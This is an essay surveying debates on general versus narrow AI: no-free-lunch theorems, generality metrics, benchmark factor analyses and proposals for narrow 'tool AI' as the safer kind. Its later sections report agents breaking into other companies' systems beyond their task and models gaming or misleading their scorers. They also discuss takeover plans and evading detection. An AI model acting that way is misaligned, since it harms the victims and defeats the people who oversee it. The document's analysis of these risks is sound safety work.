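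Hibbard argues that the ban on repeated states, though it looks artificial, holds in the physical universe, because the second law of thermodynamics keeps the universe from ever returning to exactly the same state. People can still predict what will happen because new situations resemble old ones. When all machines count equally, such resemblance doesn't help an agent predict. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure of intelligence has to weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. He suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, so that similar actions would tend to have similar results.

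These theorems do not favour specialists. A specialist also averages 50 per cent over all yes/no problems, and it does better than a generalist only on the problems that suit it. Asking for adaptability instead of performance, as Goldfeder and colleagues do, does not help, because Wolpert's theorem is already about learning. If the theorem ruled out general ability, it would rule out general adaptability too. SAI avoids this objection only because it is limited to useful tasks, and many definitions of AGI could avoid it with the same limit.

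Another version doesn't average over problems at all. For every learner, there is some task on which it will probably do badly and another learner would do perfectly. This does rule out a system that is best at everything. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) collects results of this kind for agents that look for patterns in streams of binary data. It quotes an argument that, for any learning machine, someone could build another that learns everything the first can learn "and more besides". So there is no cleverest machine. But the new machine gains breadth without losing anything it could learn before, which is hardly an argument for specialising. (The result is about what a machine can learn, not how long it takes or what it costs.)

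### Real problems have structure

Wolpert's theorem holds only if all problems are equally likely, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this kind of assumption absurd for real-world situations. If the assumption were true, a doctor's experience would be worthless, because the next patient with the same symptoms would be as likely as not to have the opposite condition.

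Goldblum and colleagues make this point precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string, which is also the basis of Legg and Hutter's weights. At most about one in 500 binary strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, so nearly every problem in Wolpert's average is noise that no method could learn. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of standard real-world image and tabular datasets, the labels of most datasets shrank to far below the size of random labels.

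This would not help a general learner much if every field had its own structure. Goldblum and colleagues therefore tested whether a network designed for one field could learn in others. They took convolutional networks, which exploit the fact that neighbouring pixels in a picture tend to be related, and gave them tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on adverts. Each column became a pixel, so neighbouring pixels were unrelated. The networks still predicted well, and the researchers attribute most of this success, based on their calculations, to a bias towards simple solutions.

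They found the same preference in language models. The short formula (2 + i) × i generates the sequence 0, 3, 8, 15, while other sequences need longer formulas. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its formula. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random parameters favoured simple, repetitive sequences.

One kind of learner can succeed in many unrelated fields because those fields tend to have simple patterns. The experiment with tables doesn't show that a vision network would beat a method designed for tables. Goldblum and colleagues also describe limits to today's general designs. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a bounded amount of computation on each input and fail at some simple problems with a recursive structure. But people discovered those limits by studying transformers, and could not have deduced them from a theorem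 that applies equally to every learner.

Two other papers question the assumption mathematically. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* considers the version of the theorem about searching for the best solution to a problem, and shows that if someone picked the probabilities of different problems at random, the chance of meeting the theorem's conditions would be zero. The real probabilities could still come very close to meeting them, which makes this result less decisive. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) suggests treating all computer programs equally, instead of all possible problems. Structured problems then get most of the weight, because short programs produce them. This seems a more sensible way to be impartial, though it brings back the difficulty of choosing a programming language.

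The remaining argument for specialising is about resources. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that training one network on several tasks can cause negative transfer, where the network gets worse at each task because the tasks compete for its capacity or pull its parameters in different directions. They also point to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and doubt that a system asked to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would match a specialist at either. They may be right about many pairs of tasks. But they accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, so the effect of breadth depends on the tasks and has to be measured case by case.

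### Hassabis's reply to LeCun

The dispute became public in December 2025. LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said the idea "makes absolutely no sense" because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, which he considers specialised. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk backed Hassabis.

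Hassabis seems to have used "universal intelligence" to mean being good at everything at once. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problems it learns from. He used "general intelligence" to mean that a system's architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models both come close to this, and called them "approximate Turing Machines", after Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any computation.

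In their 2026 paper, Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine. Even if it were, they say, it would make little difference, because real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

They are right that a definition of generality shouldn't assume unlimited time. A learner that needed a million years to master arithmetic could be general in Hassabis's sense, and nobody would find it useful. But their comparison with the space of all possible problems is no better. With ten yes/no inputs, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for giving a yes/no answer, a number with more than 300 digits. Nearly all of these rules are random tables with no pattern to learn. A person, a fly and a chess program each cover a fraction of that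 space close to zero, so the comparison doesn't show the differences that people use "general" to describe.

Hassabis also argued that, although Carlsen may not play perfect chess, it is remarkable that humans invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is difficult for Goldfeder and colleagues to explain, because they hold that humans adapt very well within the range of tasks that evolution prepared us for, and badly outside it. Either that range includes designing airliners, in which case it is very wide and "specialised" is an odd word for it, or people can adapt far beyond it. The evidence fits a middle position, in which humans have a broad but limited range and are much better at some things in it than others.

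### Ability that depends on its surroundings

Barack and Jaegle (2022) raise a philosophical objection that goes further than LeCun's. In *Extended Intelligence*, they define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that only an agent together with its context has this disposition, just as a battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together but not separately.

They illustrate this with three imaginary people who have Alzheimer's disease. Otto is looking for a museum in Manhattan and eventually finds it because the streets form a regular grid. Notto has a notebook of directions and gets there much more efficiently. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods, where there is no grid to help him, and can't find his way back to his car. The three differ in how well they can navigate because of their surroundings and tools, not their brains.

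Barack and Jaegle conclude that AGI in the strict sense is impossible, since nothing performs well regardless of context. They also deny that any test measures general ability. A collection of a hundred tasks, or even Legg and Hutter's infinite sum, defines one more specific task, which is to score well on that collection. Comparisons between agents make sense only when the tasks and conditions are fixed.

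They raise an obvious difficulty themselves. A plant needs carbon dioxide to make oxygen, but carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant, so why should Notto's notebook be part of what is intelligent? They suggest that the intelligent system includes whatever an agent needs only for particular kinds of task, and excludes whatever it needs for every kind, such as the oxygen it breathes. They admit that this test won't settle every case. Language seems to be a hard case, because they count it as part of a person's context but people use it in a huge variety of tasks.

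Their practical advice is sound whether or not the notebook is part of anyone's intelligence. A claim that a system can do a thousand tasks means little unless it specifies what tools, data and time the system had. The same applies to claims about how fast a system learns, which Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure instead of breadth. A student with a good teacher and a textbook will learn calculus faster than an equally able student with neither.

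But the objection works better against a single score for intelligence than against breadth. Barack and Jaegle discuss two imaginary agents, a Resilient Expert that does reasonably well in many different conditions and a Fragile Genius that does brilliantly in very few. They argue that which agent is more intelligent depends on how much each condition counts. The Expert is clearly more general, though, at least over the conditions in the example.

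### How range comes back into adaptability

Speed of learning can't replace breadth entirely. If speed were all that mattered, a system that could learn any new variant of chess in an hour but nothing else would rank far above one that took a week to learn each of a thousand unrelated jobs. Goldfeder and colleagues presumably wouldn't accept that ranking. Their introduction defines adaptability to include both how quickly a system learns a new task and the range of tasks it can learn, but their formal metric includes only speed.

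SAI still demands great breadth. A system must be able to learn to outdo humans at anything humans can do, and then learn useful tasks beyond that. This is a wider range than Hendrycks and colleagues require for AGI, since their ten abilities leave out physical skills. Goldfeder and colleagues reject a fixed list of skills based on human beings, and the demand that a system have them all from the start, rather than breadth itself. LeCun made a similar point in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. He holds that intelligence shows itself in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge or skills. Chollet had already argued much the same, and Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that his definition is the closest to theirs.

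They do disagree with many AGI researchers about how to achieve this range. They don't expect one uniform network to provide it, and would rather build strong specialists and combine them where necessary. They note that some language models send each input to a specialised subset of their parameters, and take this as a sign that even apparently general systems work this way. Goldblum and colleagues describe a related arrangement, in which an automatic procedure tries many different learners on a sample of the data and keeps whichever does best. They calculate that it could choose among 100 million learners using only 20,000 test examples, with little risk of picking one that had just been lucky. A system built like this might consist entirely of specialists, but it could handle most of a varied series of problems, so it would be general by the ordinary meaning of breadth.

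## Can breadth be measured apart from ability?

An AI system's average score over many tasks depends on both its ability and its breadth. If no test could separate the two, there would be little point in arguing about whether breadth belongs in the definition of intelligence.

One simple measure of breadth is how much a system's scores vary across tasks. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) compares an agent that scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on each of five tasks with one that scores 1 on four of them and 0 on the fifth. Both average 0.8, but the first seems more general. But almost any agent does worse on harder tasks, so uneven scores may only show that some of the tasks were hard.

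Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, illustrate the difference between breadth and ability with two calculators. Nobody would call a calculator general if it could only multiply even numbers. An ordinary pocket calculator also fails on numbers with too many digits, but people still consider it general for multiplication because its failures depend on how hard the problem is, not on what kind of problem it is.

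### Success plotted against difficulty

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, turned this idea into a measure. At each level of difficulty h, they work out the share of tasks that an agent gets right, ψ(h). Plotted against difficulty, these shares form a curve, from which they calculate:

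- Capability, Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve.
- M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh, the same area with each part multiplied by its difficulty, so that M is larger when the successes are on harder tasks.
- Spread, S = √(2M − Ψ²).
- Generality, Γ = 1/S.

If an agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, its capability Ψ equals that difficulty and M equals Ψ²/2. The spread is then zero and the generality infinite. If the agent instead failed some of the easy tasks and solved an equal number of harder ones, its capability would stay the same, but M and the spread would both rise.

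Suppose that difficulties run from 0 to 10 and that the tasks fall into two equally large fields. Three agents could have the same capability:

| Agent | Tasks it solves | Capability | M | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| B | Everything in one field, nothing in the other | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| C | Only tasks harder than 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 |

Only A is fully general, but B and C can solve tasks of difficulty 10 and A cannot. Systems with equal averages can therefore differ greatly in how hard a task they can solve. Finding out whether a system can do a particular hard task requires testing it on that task.

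Capability can rise without any loss of generality. If A improved until it solved everything up to difficulty 7, its capability would be 7 and its spread would still be zero. Because the largest possible spread depends on capability, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised generality score that runs from −1 to +1. A scores +1, B scores 0 and C scores −1.

A high generality score makes an agent predictable. If a fully general agent solves one task, it will also solve every easier one. The researchers contrast this with ten rats that had to tell a new smell from those they had met before, with up to 71 to remember. Most of the rats did about equally well however many smells there were. Their generality was low, and the number of smells was little help in predicting whether a rat would succeed.

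### What the measure leaves out

The formula has no term for fields. An agent that got a random half of the tasks right at every difficulty would have the same curve as B, and so the same spread. A low score shows that something other than difficulty determines where an agent fails, but finding out whether it is the field requires checking which tasks the agent failed.

The result also depends on which tasks the test includes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measure to the 12 programs in the 2005 World Computer Chess Championship, using each opponent's final score as the difficulty of beating it. The programs averaged 0.73 for normalised generality, but the test covered only chess, so they were general within chess as the pocket calculator is general within multiplication.

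Choosing the scale of difficulty is harder. Hernández-Orallo points out that capability changes even if a new scale keeps every task in the same order. If we squared all the difficulties in the example, A would solve everything up to a difficulty of 25 and have a capability of 25, while B's capability would be 50. On a logarithmic scale, A could have the higher capability. A's spread is zero on all these scales, so it remains perfectly general even though its capability no longer equals B's. He thinks some scales make more sense than others, especially if difficulty comes in units that can be added together.

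### People, animals and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used the measure to test an old hypothesis of Charles Spearman's, which in their terms means that generality should decline as capability rises. These are some of their results:

| Test | Subjects | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people | 0.45 | 0.36 |
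| Object recognition | Humans, macaques and six neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Memory for smells | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying irises, difficulty from similar flowers | 419 programs | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Classifying irises, difficulty from a decision tree | 419 programs | 0.84 | 0.11 |

In the maze test, people looked for the route through a lattice that collected the most dots. Capability and generality were almost unrelated, and about 13 per cent of them did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. In the letter series test, people worked out the missing letter in a sequence. More capable people tended to be somewhat more general on this test.

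The team also gave the letter series to 12 computer programs. Two that relied on arithmetic progressions had very high capability but were less general than most people. They solved some difficult sequences that fitted their pattern but failed on easy ones that did not. This is good evidence that a system can have high ability without comparable breadth, at least among programs designed around one method.

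The 0.92 correlation for object recognition is much less informative. Each subject saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it showed. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the range of difficulties was small, that the scores were averages for whole groups, and that the design of the experiment alone might have caused the correlation.

In the iris results, the correlation changed from negative to positive when the researchers defined difficulty differently, even though the programs and the flowers were the same. So the data give little support to Spearman's hypothesis, but they also don't establish any general rule about how breadth and ability are related.

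### One factor behind benchmark scores

Hernández-Orallo's measure describes a single agent. Testing whether strength in one field goes with strength in others requires comparing many agents, as psychologists do when they look for Spearman's general factor, g. In people, g typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in test scores.

Researchers can look for a similar factor in language models by finding the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. With five benchmarks, this sum would account for about 20 per cent of the variation if the scores were unrelated, and 100 per cent if they were perfectly correlated.

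The early results varied. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis of 29 models, in which the largest of several factors accounted for 33 per cent of the variance the benchmarks shared. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a single factor that accounted for about 66 per cent among 591 models. They thought the factor reflected achievement rather than intelligence.

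Analyses from 2026 mostly give higher figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75 per cent across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts it at almost 70 per cent, but also finds up to three factors larger than chance would produce. The newest analysis, *One Capability or Many?* (2026), gives 79.4 per cent for a set of frontier models and finds only one such factor. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the share at only about half. The models, benchmarks and methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but one factor is by far the largest in all the recent studies.

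Models that do well in one subject also tend to do well in others. Epoch AI found that benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, ranked models almost as consistently (a median correlation of 0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79). It would therefore be a mistake to treat every benchmark as a test of a separate ability. *AI Cartography* (2026) calls that assumption naive and attributes it to many leaderboards.

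### Why scores could rise together without a shared ability

Psychologists disagree about whether g causes people's test scores or merely summarises them. The same doubt applies to AI. If translation and algebra had nothing in common, but models got better at each as developers used more data and computing power, a company with a bigger budget would build a model that was better at both. One factor would then explain nearly all the differences between models, even though getting better at algebra did nothing for translation.

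Several things could have this effect in practice. In the 2023 analysis of 29 models, the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Krakauer adds that language models learn from overlapping internet text and that companies tune them for well-known benchmarks. Release dates matter too, because the models of 2019 were much worse at almost everything than those of 2025.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release dates from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, where one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. For each benchmark, he estimated the score expected from a model's release date, then analysed only how far each model was above or below it. The factor's share fell to 77 per cent, so general progress over time had inflated the original figure but couldn't explain most of the pattern. His correction does not account for size or training data,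 though. A company can release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the large one will probably do better on all five benchmarks.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, a single ability drives all the scores, and developers who improve it improve everything. In a "contingent" world, every ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

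Models that scored high on a second, weaker factor in Epoch AI's data were good at tasks such as operating a computer, but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 was among the lowest. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since the factor was only borderline significant. It suggests that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence.

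A better test would be whether the general factor predicts which models do well on a task unlike anything in their training. Outsiders would struggle to identify such a task because they don't know what the models were trained on.

The choice of models also affects the answer. AlphaZero can't take a law exam, so it doesn't appear in these analyses, which mostly compare models that companies built for many kinds of task. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI acknowledges that narrow models may score low on its overall index even if they are very capable in their own field. Among the 12,668 main entries in the paper's audit of academic evaluations, only 11 are coding specialists, and none are models tuned for medicine, law or education. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that adding many copies of one odd specialist could change the results enough to make the other agents the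 unusual ones. A strong general factor among today's chatbots is therefore weak evidence about whether a powerful specialist is possible.

### Uneven ability

Users of language models often find that ability is uneven, or "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error, where a small change of wording can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake. It cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. The experiment is too old to show where current models fail, but it shows that people can't always predict from one task how well a model will do on another.

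Researchers use "jagged" for more than one pattern. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists both sharp differences in performance between types of task and a sudden collapse once problems become too complex. By Hernández-Orallo's measure, these are nearly opposites, because an agent that collapses beyond a certain difficulty, like A in the example, is highly general, while one that succeeds at one task and fails at another of equal difficulty is not.

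Jagged ability is compatible with a strong general factor. If one factor explains 75 per cent of the variance on a benchmark, the typical gap between a model's predicted and actual score is still half as large as the typical difference between models. A benchmark score is also an average over many questions, so two models with the same score may get different questions wrong.

Factor analysis also cannot detect weaknesses that all models share, because it uses only the differences between models. If every model scored zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did in Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment, a memory test would add nothing to the variance, and the general factor would look just as strong. A general factor can show that models' abilities improve together, but not that models have the full range of human abilities.

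Krakauer argues that specialisation is increasing beneath the general factor. The general factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 per cent among seven from the following six months. He suggests that companies had begun to train models in more varied ways, but the groups are too small to establish this, and he describes his results as provisional. *One Capability or Many?* reports 79.4 per cent, which shows no clear further fall, though it uses a different set of benchmarks.

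He also removed the general factor from the scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence of trade-offs, for instance between knowledge and coding. But the method itself produces negative correlations. His five benchmarks count almost equally towards the general factor, so once it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above average on one benchmark must then be below average on others. With five benchmarks, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25. The negative average is therefore not meaningful, though the positive correlations that remain, such as the one between competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, may be.

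### Evaluating generality instead of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) think researchers should measure the generality of language models instead of trying to measure their intelligence. They argue that intelligence tests for AI usually depend on three assumptions: that a system should do well on many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that a real underlying property called intelligence explains success. They think only the first is necessary.

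In one thought experiment, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains it on all three sports. Another assumes that handball and badminton are representative, and her robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three, and finds that the sports make incompatible demands. The story supports the view that one can aim for breadth without believing in a general factor. It doesn't show that no such factor exists, because the conflict between the sports is an assumption of the story.

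Their empirical argument is that tests of intelligence do not predict what users care about. They compare scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles based on Chollet's work, with scores on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, and find that the model that scores higher on one does not always score higher on the other. This is a reasonable objection to relying on any single test. But the strong correlations across larger sets of benchmarks suggest that scores often carry over to other tasks, whatever the reason.

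Dhar and colleagues first define generality as a system's average performance over a range of tasks. They correctly point out that two systems with the same average can fail on quite different tasks, and propose also measuring how successes are spread over difficulty. They say their formula follows the one from 2021, but it instead measures how far successes lie from their own average difficulty. An agent that solved only tasks between difficulties 9 and 10 would get the same generality score as one that solved only tasks between 0 and 1, and both would score about eleven times as high as A, which solves everything up to 5. The 2021 formula avoids this problem.

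Their proposal also leaves open which tasks to include and how often each should come up, much as Legg and Hutter's definition leaves open the choice of reference computer. A robot's average score over handball, badminton and polo doesn't show whether it can swim. In practice, plotting success against difficulty separately for each field would be more useful than any single number. The curves would show that B is excellent in one field and useless in the other, and would distinguish B from an agent that gets half of everything right by luck.

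## The case for narrow systems as the safer kind

Ability does not require breadth, so developers could in principle build systems that are superhuman at one thing and useless at everything else. Several people who worry about advanced AI think developers should build such systems. A program that predicts how proteins fold is valuable to medicine, yet it contains no information about hospitals, governments or the people who use it. If programs like this could supply most of what people want from AI, there would be little reason to accept the dangers of a system that can do everything.

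### What the proposals would restrict

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services instead of a single mind. Each service does a bounded task with limited time and resources. A translation service, for example, takes in a text, outputs a translation and stops. Gathering money or resisting shutdown would not help it translate the text, so training it to translate well and efficiently gives it no reason to do either. The service doesn't improve itself, because its developers, or other services that specialise in development, build its replacement separately. Together the services could do everything people expect of AGI, including creating new services on request, without any one of them having to be general.

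Aguirre, a physicist, thinks the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (his word for agency), generality and intelligence. He worries least about systems with only one. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable. Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and he would ban building any system with all three at or above the level of top human experts.

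He calls the permitted systems "tool AI", which is a wider category than narrow AI. It includes general systems that are no better than people and "oracles", which are general systems that answer questions but take no action. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, also calls for "tool AI" in place of AGI and likewise uses the term for AI that people can control.

Roman Yampolskiy, a professor at the University of Louisville, would limit the breadth of AI systems. Viet Nam News (2026) reports that he argued for "useful narrow tools for specific problems", such as protein folding, at a conference in Seoul in September 2026. He thinks such tools could bring much of the financial and scientific benefit of AI. He also wants people to stay in charge of them, because he thinks the main problems start when a tool becomes an agent with access to someone's email and bank account.

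The Nobel laureate economist Daron Acemoglu reached a similar recommendation in October 2026 for a different reason. In The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, he says he sees no compelling evidence that AI models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. He blames the practice of tuning one large model to score well at coding, then legal work, then advanced mathematics, because each round changes the parameters of the whole model. He suspects that each round also distorts the model's behaviour elsewhere, though he admits that nobody can know for sure. He compares the result to a car with an impressive engine whose steering and brakes don't work. He would prefer applications for single domains, each with carefully chosen measures of success.

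Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, would restrict agency rather than breadth. His proposed "Scientist AI" would explain and predict things in many fields, but would have no goals of its own and take no action in the world.

| Proposal | May one system be broad? | May it act by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's services | In its knowledge, but not in its task | Yes, within a bounded task |
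| Aguirre's tool AI | Yes, unless it is also highly autonomous and superhuman | Yes, unless it is also broad and superhuman |
| Yampolskiy's narrow tools | No | No |
| Acemoglu's domain-specific applications | Not in what people use it for | He does not rule it out |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | Yes | No |

Evidence for one of these proposals therefore does not always support another. If a general oracle turned out to be safe, that would support Bengio's proposal but not Yampolskiy's.

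### What a narrow system does not know

A system that works against its operators usually has to know something about them. To hide a fault from an inspector, for example, it needs to know what inspectors look for. AlphaZero's chess network, by contrast, receives only the state of a game. As Drexler points out, no system can perform a task that requires information it lacks, and no component can pass on information it lacks to another, whatever code they use. Developers can therefore limit a system by choosing its training data. They can also clear its memory after each task so that it doesn't accumulate knowledge while in use.

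However, many narrow tasks need broad knowledge, and a system that has to understand people to do its job can't be made safe by keeping it ignorant of them. Drexler himself thinks the best translator would know a good deal of psychology, philosophy, history, chemistry and engineering. Aguirre makes a similar point about driving, which looks like a narrow task but takes extensive knowledge of the world to do reliably.

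In these cases, Drexler relies instead on training that rewards good results and penalises wasted computation, which should squeeze out whatever doesn't serve the task. Well-optimised components, he writes, will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". His more careful claim is that a system trained this way won't use much computation on anything irrelevant to its objective. It could still do harmful things that take little computation or that improve its score. Misleading whoever assigns the score would improve it, and Acemoglu complains about this kind of behaviour. So the protection looks strong for a chess network but much weaker for a translator.

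Ignorance also creates a risk, because a system with no information about people cannot recognise when it is about to hurt someone. Aguirre remarks that current language models have enough common sense to avoid foolish moral mistakes. Drexler would put that knowledge in a separate component that predicts whether people would approve of an action. This may work, but the system as a whole would then contain knowledge about people.

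### Failures that stay within the task

Aguirre observes that a top chess program makes moves nobody could predict, but it only plays chess. A general system's range of behavior is unpredictable too. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, for example, and it developed abilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended. Yampolskiy likewise argues that a narrow system usually fails within a limited task, while a general agent can fail in many more ways.

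This is probably the most persuasive argument for narrowness, but a failure can stay within a system's task and still do great harm if enough depends on the system's output. The essayist Gwern gives a mild example in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A navigation app only suggests routes, but many drivers follow them, and if the app gives each driver the route that is best for that driver alone, it can make traffic worse for everybody. People in Los Angeles regularly accuse these apps of doing so.

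Aguirre accepts that narrow systems can be dangerous. He says that an AI expert in virology should probably face stricter regulation than its breadth alone would suggest, even if it only answers questions. In his view, a tool such as a chainsaw can be dangerous, but it isn't inherently unsafe in the way a pet tiger is. People can also deliberately use a specialised system to cause harm, even when it works as intended.

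Acemoglu expects domain-specific applications to limit the problems caused when a model games its measures of success. If people optimise a model for legal work and use it for nothing else, he argues, its attempts to game those measures in law shouldn't cause problems elsewhere. But he also says that a realistic application would use some of the capabilities of a large general model. A legal assistant built this way may also be able to write code and find its way around a computer network, even though its intended use is narrow.

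The incidents that prompted his article suggest this matters. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they acknowledged in their logged reasoning that the break-in was outside the intended scope, but went on because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Anthropic blamed its own security breaches partly on a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task". The agents pursued narrow goals in ways that weren't narrow, because they had other abilities and could reach other people's computers. A model with no ability outside law would be much safer in this respect, if training on legal work alone can produce one.

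### Testing a system before release

A stable product with one purpose is easier to test than a system that people can ask to do anything. Drexler adds that developers can test each component of a larger system separately and in varied settings. For example, a component that only recognises objects in pictures has no goals that would give it a reason to behave well during the test and badly afterwards.

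Testers can try most of the possible inputs only in very small tasks. There are, for example, 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, a number with more than 3,000 digits. For larger tasks, testers have to take a sample. Suppose a system handles 3,000 randomly chosen cases without a failure. If its true failure rate were one in a thousand, the chance of this would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the testers can be fairly confident that the real rate is lower.

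The same claim about each of a thousand unrelated uses would take three million cases, and the developers of a general system may not even know all its uses. Narrow systems therefore have an advantage, which fits Aguirre's demand that developers back any guarantee with a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He hopes that mathematical proof will eventually provide stronger guarantees. Several researchers, including Tegmark and Bengio, have explored programs with provable properties, such as that a person can always shut them down. So far such proofs are possible only for quite short programs and simple properties.

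Rare situations are harder to test. Gwern points out that records of human experts at work have large gaps, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and so rarely face the situations that follow them. A system that learns from such records can be reliable in routine use and behave bizarrely outside it. Testers who draw their cases from the same records won't notice the problem.

A general system might cope better in those situations because it has other knowledge to fall back on. As a compromise, Aguirre suggests that developers spend half their computing budget on general training and half on a narrow range of tasks. The resulting system would be superhuman in its speciality and near-human at other things. It would also be harder to test than a purely narrow system, so a developer has to choose between more predictable behaviour in ordinary cases and better behaviour in unusual ones.

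### Plans that need several kinds of skill

A system that tried to take power from people would probably need to break into computers, obtain money, persuade people to help and avoid detection. A system confined to one field could do one of these at most. Drexler suggests that dividing skills among services would also make dangerous plans easier to spot. People would expect a system that organises food production to call on services for cooking and delivery, so a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins could set off an alarm, even if nobody understood how the system or the service worked inside.

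*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, a contest entry by a self-described outsider, argues that a network with frozen parameters can't carry out a plan with several stages, because it can't keep track of which steps it has completed. Developers usually freeze a network's parameters before they release it, which prevents it from forming new memories. But the argument holds only if nothing else keeps a record. Developers routinely give models access to documents and other software, and a frozen model can read its own notes and continue from there. Even if the argument held, it wouldn't favor narrow systems, because a general system with frozen parameters would have the same limitation.

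The main objection to separating skills is that someone can put them back together. Drexler agrees that people could combine services into something that behaves like a single AGI agent. He is also concerned that a group of services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He expects researchers to meet many small problems of this kind first and learn from them, rather than suddenly confront a powerful agent.

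He rejects the common assumption that a group of intelligent systems must act as one. A client can consult one service and then its competitor, or have one service propose a plan and another criticise it. Some services are fixed functions, like a program that turns one text into another, and can't negotiate with anybody. This is a good answer to the fear that services would conspire spontaneously, but a weaker one to the risk that a person, or a program written to do so, would connect them on purpose.

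The argument also depends on the assumption that a catastrophe requires several skills. Sotala's idea of a crucial capability challenges this, since one sufficiently powerful ability might be enough.

### Whether people would keep to narrow systems

These objections all concern whether narrowness makes a system safe. Other objections are about how people behave. Even if narrow tools were perfectly safe, people might abandon them for something more useful.

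Gwern's essay is the best-known argument of this sort, though it is about agency. It replies to Holden Karnofsky, who proposed "tool AI" in 2011 as a safer model for future systems. Karnofsky compared two kinds of program that both calculate which action would score highest by some measure. A tool displays and explains the result, whereas an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky thought even an AGI could work this way.

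Gwern first replies that agents are worth more money. Under Amdahl's law, the slowest step limits how much a process can gain from improvements to the others. If a trading program and the person who approves its decisions each account for half the time a trade takes, making the program ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster. No improvement to the program could more than double the speed of the process. Without the person, the improved program would be 20 times faster than the original process. The owner therefore loses more by keeping a person involved as the program improves.

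People may also stop being useful as a check. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, according to Gwern, victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

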